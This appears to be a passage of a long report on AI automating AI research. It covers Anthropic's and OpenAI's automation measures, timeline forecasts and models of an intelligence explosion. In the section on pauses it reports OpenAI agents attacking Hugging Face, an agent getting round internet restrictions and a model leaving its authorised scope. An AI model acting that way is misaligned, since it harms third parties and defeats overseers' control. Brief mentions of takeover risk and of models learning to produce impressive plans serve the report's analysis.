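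### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Benchmarks have become less useful to the companies themselves. When Anthropic assessed in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace its entry-level researchers, the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily replace them, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that this conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to publish measurements of their agents' work.

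OpenAI claims that its automated research intern can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the evidence it published on 6 September is weaker than the claim. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of even the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and OpenAI published no success rate for longer tasks. Human interns need correcting too, so the claim may be fair, but the system often needs help within a single working day.

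The agents have changed how OpenAI's researchers run experiments. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The list has more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every group grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. Measuring by length of text understates planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also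 says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to express the agents' role as a single percentage. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work without people. At AL3, "collaborates", the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

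In the example of the mathematics problems, a researcher at AL3 would tell Claude to write the sorting code, check the code herself, and then tell Claude how to set up the training runs. At AL4 she would ask Claude to find out whether easy problems should come first, and then review its work. In both cases she would have thought of the question herself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index could reach 100% at AL4 with people still choosing every question.

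The number is also hard to check. Anthropic took its evidence from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias could distort the 26% without creating the rise, so the increase from almost nothing to a quarter of the work in six months is probably real, even if the exact figures are wrong.

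Anthropic also reports that Claude completed 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks without needing correction in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, although a Claude model again judged the results. In one case, an upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else, and in about two hours it found the single setting responsible, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Claude repeatedly had to decide what to test next, but it could tell at once whether each test had worked by checking whether the jobs still crashed.

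### Can research taste be trained?

Anthropic writes that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also considers the possibility that more data and computing can't supply the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, AI would need a new idea as significant as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

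The main reason for optimism is that AI companies can produce their own training data. Every experiment provides an example for teaching research taste, since someone predicted that it was worth running and the result showed whether they were right. A company with 1,000 processors could run 48,000 half-hour experiments a day and train a model to predict which ones succeed. Chen and colleagues propose using such models to decide which expensive experiments to run first. The failures in the shadow evaluation also look partly like bad habits, such as giving up early and leaving money unspent, which may be easier to correct through training than a lack of insight.

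But a model trained on quick experiments may learn the wrong lessons, because a change that helps a small model can fail in a large one. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a company that does them one after another gets at most four results a year, far too few to train a model on. Quick experiments are still of some use, since researchers already predict some large-scale results from small ones, but there will be little data for decisions about the largest runs, which matter most.

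For some parts of research, even waiting longer doesn't produce a reliable answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise, and that automating them could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. The same difficulty affects training. If people reward the research plans that impress them, a model will learn to write impressive plans, which may not lead to discoveries.

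The evidence so far supports the optimists about one kind of research taste, guessing which change will improve a known measure. Models already do this well in some settings, and the training signal is plentiful. There is much less reason to expect rapid progress in choosing what to measure, or in noticing that a whole line of research is mistaken, because no one has shown a comparable training signal for either.

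How much this limits an AI researcher depends on the kind of research AI companies do. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a system with only the first kind of taste could do most of the research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is hill climbing on a well-defined goal.

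## When forecasters expect these systems

No system yet does the whole job of a software engineer, mathematician or AI researcher, so forecasters have to extend a trend and decide what point on it would correspond to doing the whole job. For coding and AI research, the usual trend is METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls it, despite its flaws, the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will take over coding.

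### Turning a doubling time into a date

In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose an AI counts as a software engineer once its horizon reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow 125-fold, which takes

log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 doublings.

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait. Requiring three work-years instead of one adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 doublings.

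| Doubling time | Wait for one work-year | Wait for three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 1.7 years, to late 2027 | 2.1 years, to spring 2028 |
| Four months (a common recent estimate) | 2.3 years, to mid-2028 | 2.9 years, to early 2029 |
| 207 days (close to the trend since 2019) | 4 years, to early 2030 | 4.8 years, to early 2031 |

The choice of doubling time shifts the forecast date by more than two years, while tripling the task length shifts it by only five to eleven months.

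The 16-hour starting point is also uncertain, because it is only a lower bound. If the true figure were 64 hours, every date in the table would be two doublings earlier, which is six months at the fastest rate and nearly 14 months at the slowest.

The starting point also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' horizons are around 20 times METR's figure on software tasks that are cheap and easy to verify, but only a half or a third of that figure on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 20 makes the date 17 months earlier, and a factor of two or three makes it four to six months later. Naam's much larger gap at 80% success, a factor of 33 at OpenAI, would make it 20 months later. He thinks the gap is growing, and if so, no fixed correction will be enough.

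The figures reported from METR's November update provide a more recent starting point, with a time horizon of one working week (40 hours) and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, reaching 2,000 hours would take 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, which points to May 2028.

### What the AI Futures model adds

These sums leave out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development along the way, which the AI Futures Project's model includes. The model starts from an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would need. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that amount, given the trends in its hardware and staff and the growing help it gets from AI. That help shortens the later doublings, while slower growth in hardware and staff lengthens them.

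These forecasts also depend on how long a horizon an automated coder is assumed to need. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, used to require an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He and his colleague Eli Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, because METR's new task set and the newest models both pointed to faster growth.

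Changing the required time horizon and the doubling time can move a simple extrapolation by about two years. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so it would take nine doublings to reach a work-year. At four months per doubling, that would happen in March 2029. Kokotajlo's old requirement and doubling time would have given early 2031. In April, his median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, earlier than the simple extrapolation, as one would expect if AI help shortens the later doublings.

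By August the AI Futures Project had looked for alternatives to the time horizon, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. One alternative is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters prefer another, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

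wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the time the excess takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. The wait is then about 21 months from August 2026, which again gives May 2028.

Today's uplift is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. An April survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The formula gives autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4 and spring 2030 with 1.04.

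Horizon, revenue and uplift all led to similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model's probabilities were too high. To allow for whatever the model leaves out, he lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

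### The November revision

In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed these forecasts more than any earlier evidence had. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

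| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland now expects the harder milestone about three years before the date he gave in April for the easier one, so his forecast moved by more than the gap between the two dates.

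Lifland and colleagues used several methods to arrive at 2027. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending the levels in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives late 2027. Employees' estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour give mid-2028, although employees may be too optimistic. None of these extrapolations includes any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late.

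However, the routes share much of their evidence. They rely heavily on Anthropic's reports about itself and on METR's assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Any date for full automation based on the automation index also depends on how the index's top level grows, and that level was still empty in August.

The earliest date, a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, came from filtering the AI Futures model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. These futures were rare, with parameters that happened to make progress unusually fast. METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so using a single value makes the result look more certain than it is. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up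 of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They suggest several possible reasons why the original model was wrong, but have not settled on one. Until they do, the filtered model deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

Lifland's older "benchmarks plus gaps" argument does not depend on finding the right time horizon. It has four steps:

1. Choose an endpoint. Lifland chose AI that makes algorithmic progress five times as fast as it would be without any AI from after 2024. He thought this would take nearly full automation of research engineering, along with the research taste of at least a median researcher at a leading company.
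2. Choose the most relevant benchmark and extrapolate to the date when models reach the top of it. He used RE-Bench, and in 2025 gave about even odds that models would get there by the end of that year.
3. List what such a model would still lack. It might be unable to do much longer tasks, to work with poor feedback or to handle large bodies of code, and it might be too slow or expensive. Some gaps will be missing from the list.
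4. Estimate how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjust for the growth of computing power and for AI's own help.

Lifland concluded that the endpoint could plausibly arrive by the end of 2028. He called the last step the most important and the one he was least sure of, and critics focused on it. AI companies train their models to improve on anything they can measure, so a gap is almost by definition something nobody measures well, and progress on benchmarks would be a poor guide to progress on gaps. One programmer pointed out that the models of early 2025 would easily beat him in a coding competition but could not do his job for even an hour.

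Another objection is that AGI may need new concepts, and that engineers, human or artificial, mostly refine existing ones. Lifland replied that making experiments easier to run should make conceptual breakthroughs more frequent too. This answers the objection only if breakthroughs are rare because researchers run too few experiments.

Since then, P-Zero Research's TasteVal benchmark has begun to measure part of one gap by testing how well models design experiments and interpret the results, using eight tasks from real AI development. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that the measured skill has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. This progress is much faster than the critics would have predicted, but TasteVal does not test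 how well models choose problems. METR's November update included a task closer to that, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The critics seem to have been wrong about how long a gap can stay unmeasured, but right so far about models' ability to choose problems.

### Other forecasts

In October, Jack Clark of Anthropic brought forward his forecast for full recursive self-improvement because of TasteVal and recent mathematical results. He now thinks it is more likely to become possible in 2027, not 2028 as he previously thought. In May, according to The Decoder, he gave an AI that builds its successor without human involvement about a 30% chance of arriving by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

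In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks the AI Futures Project's new dates are a little too early. Unless someone slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

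Surveys and prediction platforms give later dates, usually for broader systems. The table includes forecasts from Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. OpenAI's date for its automated researcher is a target, and a company may choose an early target date to motivate its staff.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Stated |
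|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated | November 2026 |
| Clark | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely 2027 than 2028 | None stated | October 2026 |
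| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as technically feasible | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | None stated | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None stated | March 2025 |
| Redwood Research | Powerful AI | About 6% by early 2027; over 50% within ten years | None stated | About November 2025 |
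| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 80% before 2100; median 2050 | Median assumes arrival before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047 | Arrival before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science | 2023 |
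| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of all occupations | Median 2116 | No major disruption to science | 2023 |

### Different milestones or different beliefs?

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. Metaculus forecasters expect AI to pass the harder of their two AGI tests four years after the easier one. The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey is far longer than any plausible delay between its two milestones, so the wording of the questions must have affected respondents' answers.

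The spread is smaller when people forecast the same thing. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart on the automated coder, and their estimates of the doubling time for METR's horizon differed by only half a month. A forecaster can also expect one milestone earlier than others do and another later. In the LessWrong discussion of the *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one commenter first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then, after a closer look, near Lifland's. They expected a shorter wait for the automated coder and a longer one for TED-AI, and added that their views were not very stable.

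Differences in definition explain little of the largest disagreements. TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI both require expert performance across a very wide range of work. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the Institute's experts have a median of 2050 for AGI and give a 20% chance that most of them will still not agree by 2100 that it exists. The surveys were half a year apart, and METR's assessment came out between them, but a single report is unlikely to shift a whole panel's forecast by two decades.

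Redwood Research and Anthropic disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. Redwood Research took Anthropic to mean roughly a 50% chance by early 2027 and put its own estimate at 6%, mainly because that date required much faster progress than any measured trend. It accepted that AI could eventually speed up AI research greatly, but expected this to happen only at a higher level of capability, too late for 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that even the existing trends will continue, and expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Forecasters who expect AI help to have large effects before full automation give earlier dates than those who expect the remaining human work to limit progress.

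### How past forecasts have done

*AI 2027* is the easiest forecast to grade because it contains many dated numbers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a later note to *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely single year for the arrival of superhuman AI, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because AI could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still give later years 70% in total. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's overall timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

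*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July and to a range of 70–90% in August. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI automates coding about 1.75 years after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 2.33 years, until the summer of 2027.

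Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up from AI, the most important measure, had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% average mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues believed that AI-driven acceleration, which had been furthest behind in February, was five months ahead of the scenario, and it had become the strongest evidence for the forecast. Either the acceleration was sudden, or the estimates of it are still too rough to compare.

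The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project sees no sign that this has happened. The group also says the scenario's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI.

Many careful forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she already found those forecasts too conservative. The horizon of a working week reported in November is near the top of her January range, although METR measured it on different tasks. Superforecasters also underestimated progress on the Clay problems. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential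 RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi thinks people who changed their minds over METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

Forecasts from AI companies have instead been too early. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025. Redwood Research concluded that this had not happened, though it called the situation complicated.

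Anthropic forecasts powerful AI in early 2027. Redwood Research worked backwards from March 2027 to find the earlier milestones this implied. On a path that seemed consistent with the forecast, AI would succeed at most day-long engineering tasks inside Anthropic by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June and most tasks of many months by September. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic's models would have to be extraordinarily far ahead of OpenAI's to be on this path.

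Redwood Research, by contrast, underestimated progress on benchmarks. The trend it relied on implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached both about nine months early. It had also expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. Its predictions about ordinary work look more accurate. It expected that by early 2027, AI would make research engineers about twice as fast and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a full day.

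Sceptics have therefore been wrong most often about tasks whose results a program can check, and optimists about how soon AI would do a company's ordinary work without human help. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either pattern, because it concerns the pace of progress with people still involved.

### Pauses and delayed releases

Lifland and colleagues' dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project has stated this condition in all its forecasts since August 2026, after realising that its forecasters had been making different assumptions about a slowdown.

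OpenAI has already slowed down several times. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got round its internet restrictions, and OpenAI announced that it was pausing other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

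A complete stop delays a milestone by about as long as it lasts, and a company that works at half speed for a year loses six months. A two-week stop is about a ninth of a four-month doubling time, much less than the uncertainty in METR's starting point. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October despite the pauses. But a ban on using the best models with tools also takes away the agents that researchers rely on, so this kind of pause causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research.

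Incidents can also slow progress by changing what people work on. The time OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, through new hires and researchers moving from other projects. It grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. Some of that work may make later models more useful, but much of the time would otherwise have been spent making them more capable.

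A company that shelves a release can keep using the model internally, so shelving it delays public evidence of the capability but not necessarily the capability itself. According to Zvi, the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included, so anyone who tracks only public models could date a milestone months late.

A pause by one company may have little effect on when the first superhuman AI researcher arrives if a competitor builds one first. An industry-wide slowdown would have a far larger effect, and Lifland and colleagues are calling for one, followed by an international agreement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Her overall probability for 2027 is 42% (0.7 × 0.6). If the slowdown happens, the system's absence in 2027 won't show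 whether her 60% was too high.

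## The argument that such a system is enough for continued self-improvement

Many forecasters expect that once there is a superhuman AI researcher, AI will keep improving without help from human researchers. Some also think that automating AI research alone would lead to AI that can do everything else. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of this argument in which robotics may take longer and medicine and law may adopt AI slowly, but automating AI research is still "enough to kick off intense feedback loops" because the automated engineers would solve whatever problems remained.

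The argument goes like this:

1. AI research consists mostly of writing code, doing mathematics, and running and interpreting experiments.
2. A system with expert skill in all of these can therefore do AI research without people.
3. A company can run a huge number of copies of the system, and each copy works faster than a person.
4. The copies build better AI, which makes a larger or more skilled research staff.
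5. So AI progress continues without human researchers.

An AI software engineer or mathematician is not enough for this argument, because people would still have to choose the experiments. Some researchers think such a system would nearly be able to do AI research too. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a scientist at a leading AI company says that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The agents tested so far give less reason for confidence in this, because they do much better when every attempt gets a score.

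Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies a company could run. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, tokens being the pieces of words that language models read and write. On RE-Bench, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amount represents one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 20 million researchers.

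Chan and colleagues say their estimate of 20 million researchers could be off by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's models and that no hardware is used to serve customers. But even 5% of 20 million would be a million researchers.

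A workforce of that size would probably speed up research a great deal at first. Progress would then accelerate, keep its new pace or slow down, depending on how quickly the new researchers improved AI and how quickly further improvements became harder to find.

### A model of the feedback loop

Most analyses of this question adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

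dS/dt = c L^λ S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software (how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of hardware), L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each time the level of software doubles, the percentage rate at which the same staff can improve it halves.

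With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the steady growth of the population that produces it. AI could provide a much faster-growing research population. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient allows the company to run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. Writing L = kS turns the equation into

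dS/dt = c k^λ S^(1+λ−β).

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The table shows the result when β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time that Chan and colleagues use for training efficiency.

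| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 7.6 years | 38 years |

When r is 1.2, any number of doublings fits into 2.9 years, so the software level in the model becomes infinite at that point. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will approach computational and physical limits. The model is useful only before that happens, but the gains by then could still be very large.

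### Estimates of r

r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so researchers can estimate it from history. For example, if software in some field became eight times as efficient (three doublings) while cumulative research effort quadrupled (two doublings), r would be 1.5.

Eth and Davidson compared how fast software was improving with how fast research effort was growing in several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software was probably improving faster, which puts r, the ratio of the two growth rates, above 1. They therefore argue that the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, even on fixed hardware.

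*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) discusses estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues give 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

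Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. AI would then progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace. This assumes that r stays the same and nothing else holds research back.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model normally allows at most a doubling of speed. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1 and progress would not accelerate. However, when labour and software both grow steadily, only r, the ratio of λ to β, can be estimated from the data, so it makes more sense to keep r fixed and lower both exponents. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead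 of 17.

The measure of research labour is also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. If the true workforce went through one and a half times as many doublings as the author count, an estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.93.

Another problem is that researchers had more hardware every year in the period the estimates cover. Some ideas, such as the transformer, help much more in large models than in small ones, so part of the apparent software progress may be due to more hardware. Chan and colleagues expect this to make the estimates too high for the case that matters here, in which hardware is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements to scaffolds and to the later stages of training, and this omission would make them too low.

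It is also unclear what S should measure. The existing estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained model. A better training method may produce a more skilled researcher instead of one that is cheaper to run, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers would equal the more skilled one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. It proposes separating progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. Greater efficiency allows more copies to run, but they add labour only to tasks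 that AI can already do. A company with millions of copies that all have poor research taste might therefore gain little from doubling their number. But if numbers can't replace talent, an advance that makes AI a better scientist is worth more than the standard model allows, and the true r could be higher.

Economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the evidence for r above 1 is suggestive but highly uncertain, and that experiments would help more than further analysis of the same data. AI companies could help by disclosing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

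Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the year after AI research is fully automated, holding computing power constant. They concluded that AI progress could easily average more than 3 times its recent pace over that year and might exceed 10 times, but would not reach 30 times without a major paradigm change. They add that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

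### Progress without a ceiling

If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate of software keeps falling, but software still eventually passes every level. In the table's slowest case, it eventually grows as the fifth power of time. Someone can therefore reject an intelligence explosion without believing that self-improvement will hit a ceiling.

But Ord points out that in a model this simple, diminishing returns alone can never stop progress, so the model can't be used as evidence that there is no ceiling. Modeling a ceiling at K requires an extra term, such as a factor of (1 − S/K) on the right-hand side. Growth then follows the original curve closely while S is far below K, and falls to zero as S approaches K. Early data would fit both versions about equally well, so even with a good estimate of r, we can't tell whether self-improvement will level off.

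Ord lists several possible limits to self-improvement. The most distant come from physics and the nature of intelligence, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. A much closer limit might be neural networks themselves, which may use computing power so poorly that even the best possible network falls far short of what another design could do. The available data may also lack the information needed to learn some skills. Finally, self-improvement may stall early because of weaknesses in the system that began it. This is the greatest danger for a narrow AGI, which by definition starts with gaps in its abilities.

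A distant ceiling would make little difference to the next few years. If the ceiling K were a million times the present level and r were 1.2, software would come close to it in about three years.

Papers also define the same term differently, which adds to the confusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI being enough to accelerate AI progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for AI compressing years of progress into months or less, which is far easier to achieve.

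| Claim about self-improvement | What it requires in the standard model |
|---|---|
| AI helps build better AI | AI supplies some of the research labour |
| Progress never levels off | Any r above 0, and no ceiling |
| Progress keeps up its percentage pace | r of at least 1 |
| Progress accelerates without more people or hardware | r above 1 |
| Capabilities become infinite in a finite time | r above 1 forever, and no delay between improvements |

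An infinite value can also mean very little, depending on the measure. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

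### How long each round takes

Improvement comes in rounds. A company finds a better method, applies it to a model and then puts the new model to work on research. The standard equation instead treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made every AI researcher better. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It ranges from seconds for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, through months for a better method of initial training, to decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines.

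If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, capabilities can't become infinite by any date. Only a finite number of rounds can happen before then, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that infinite growth in a finite time requires two things:

- The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds must add up to infinity.

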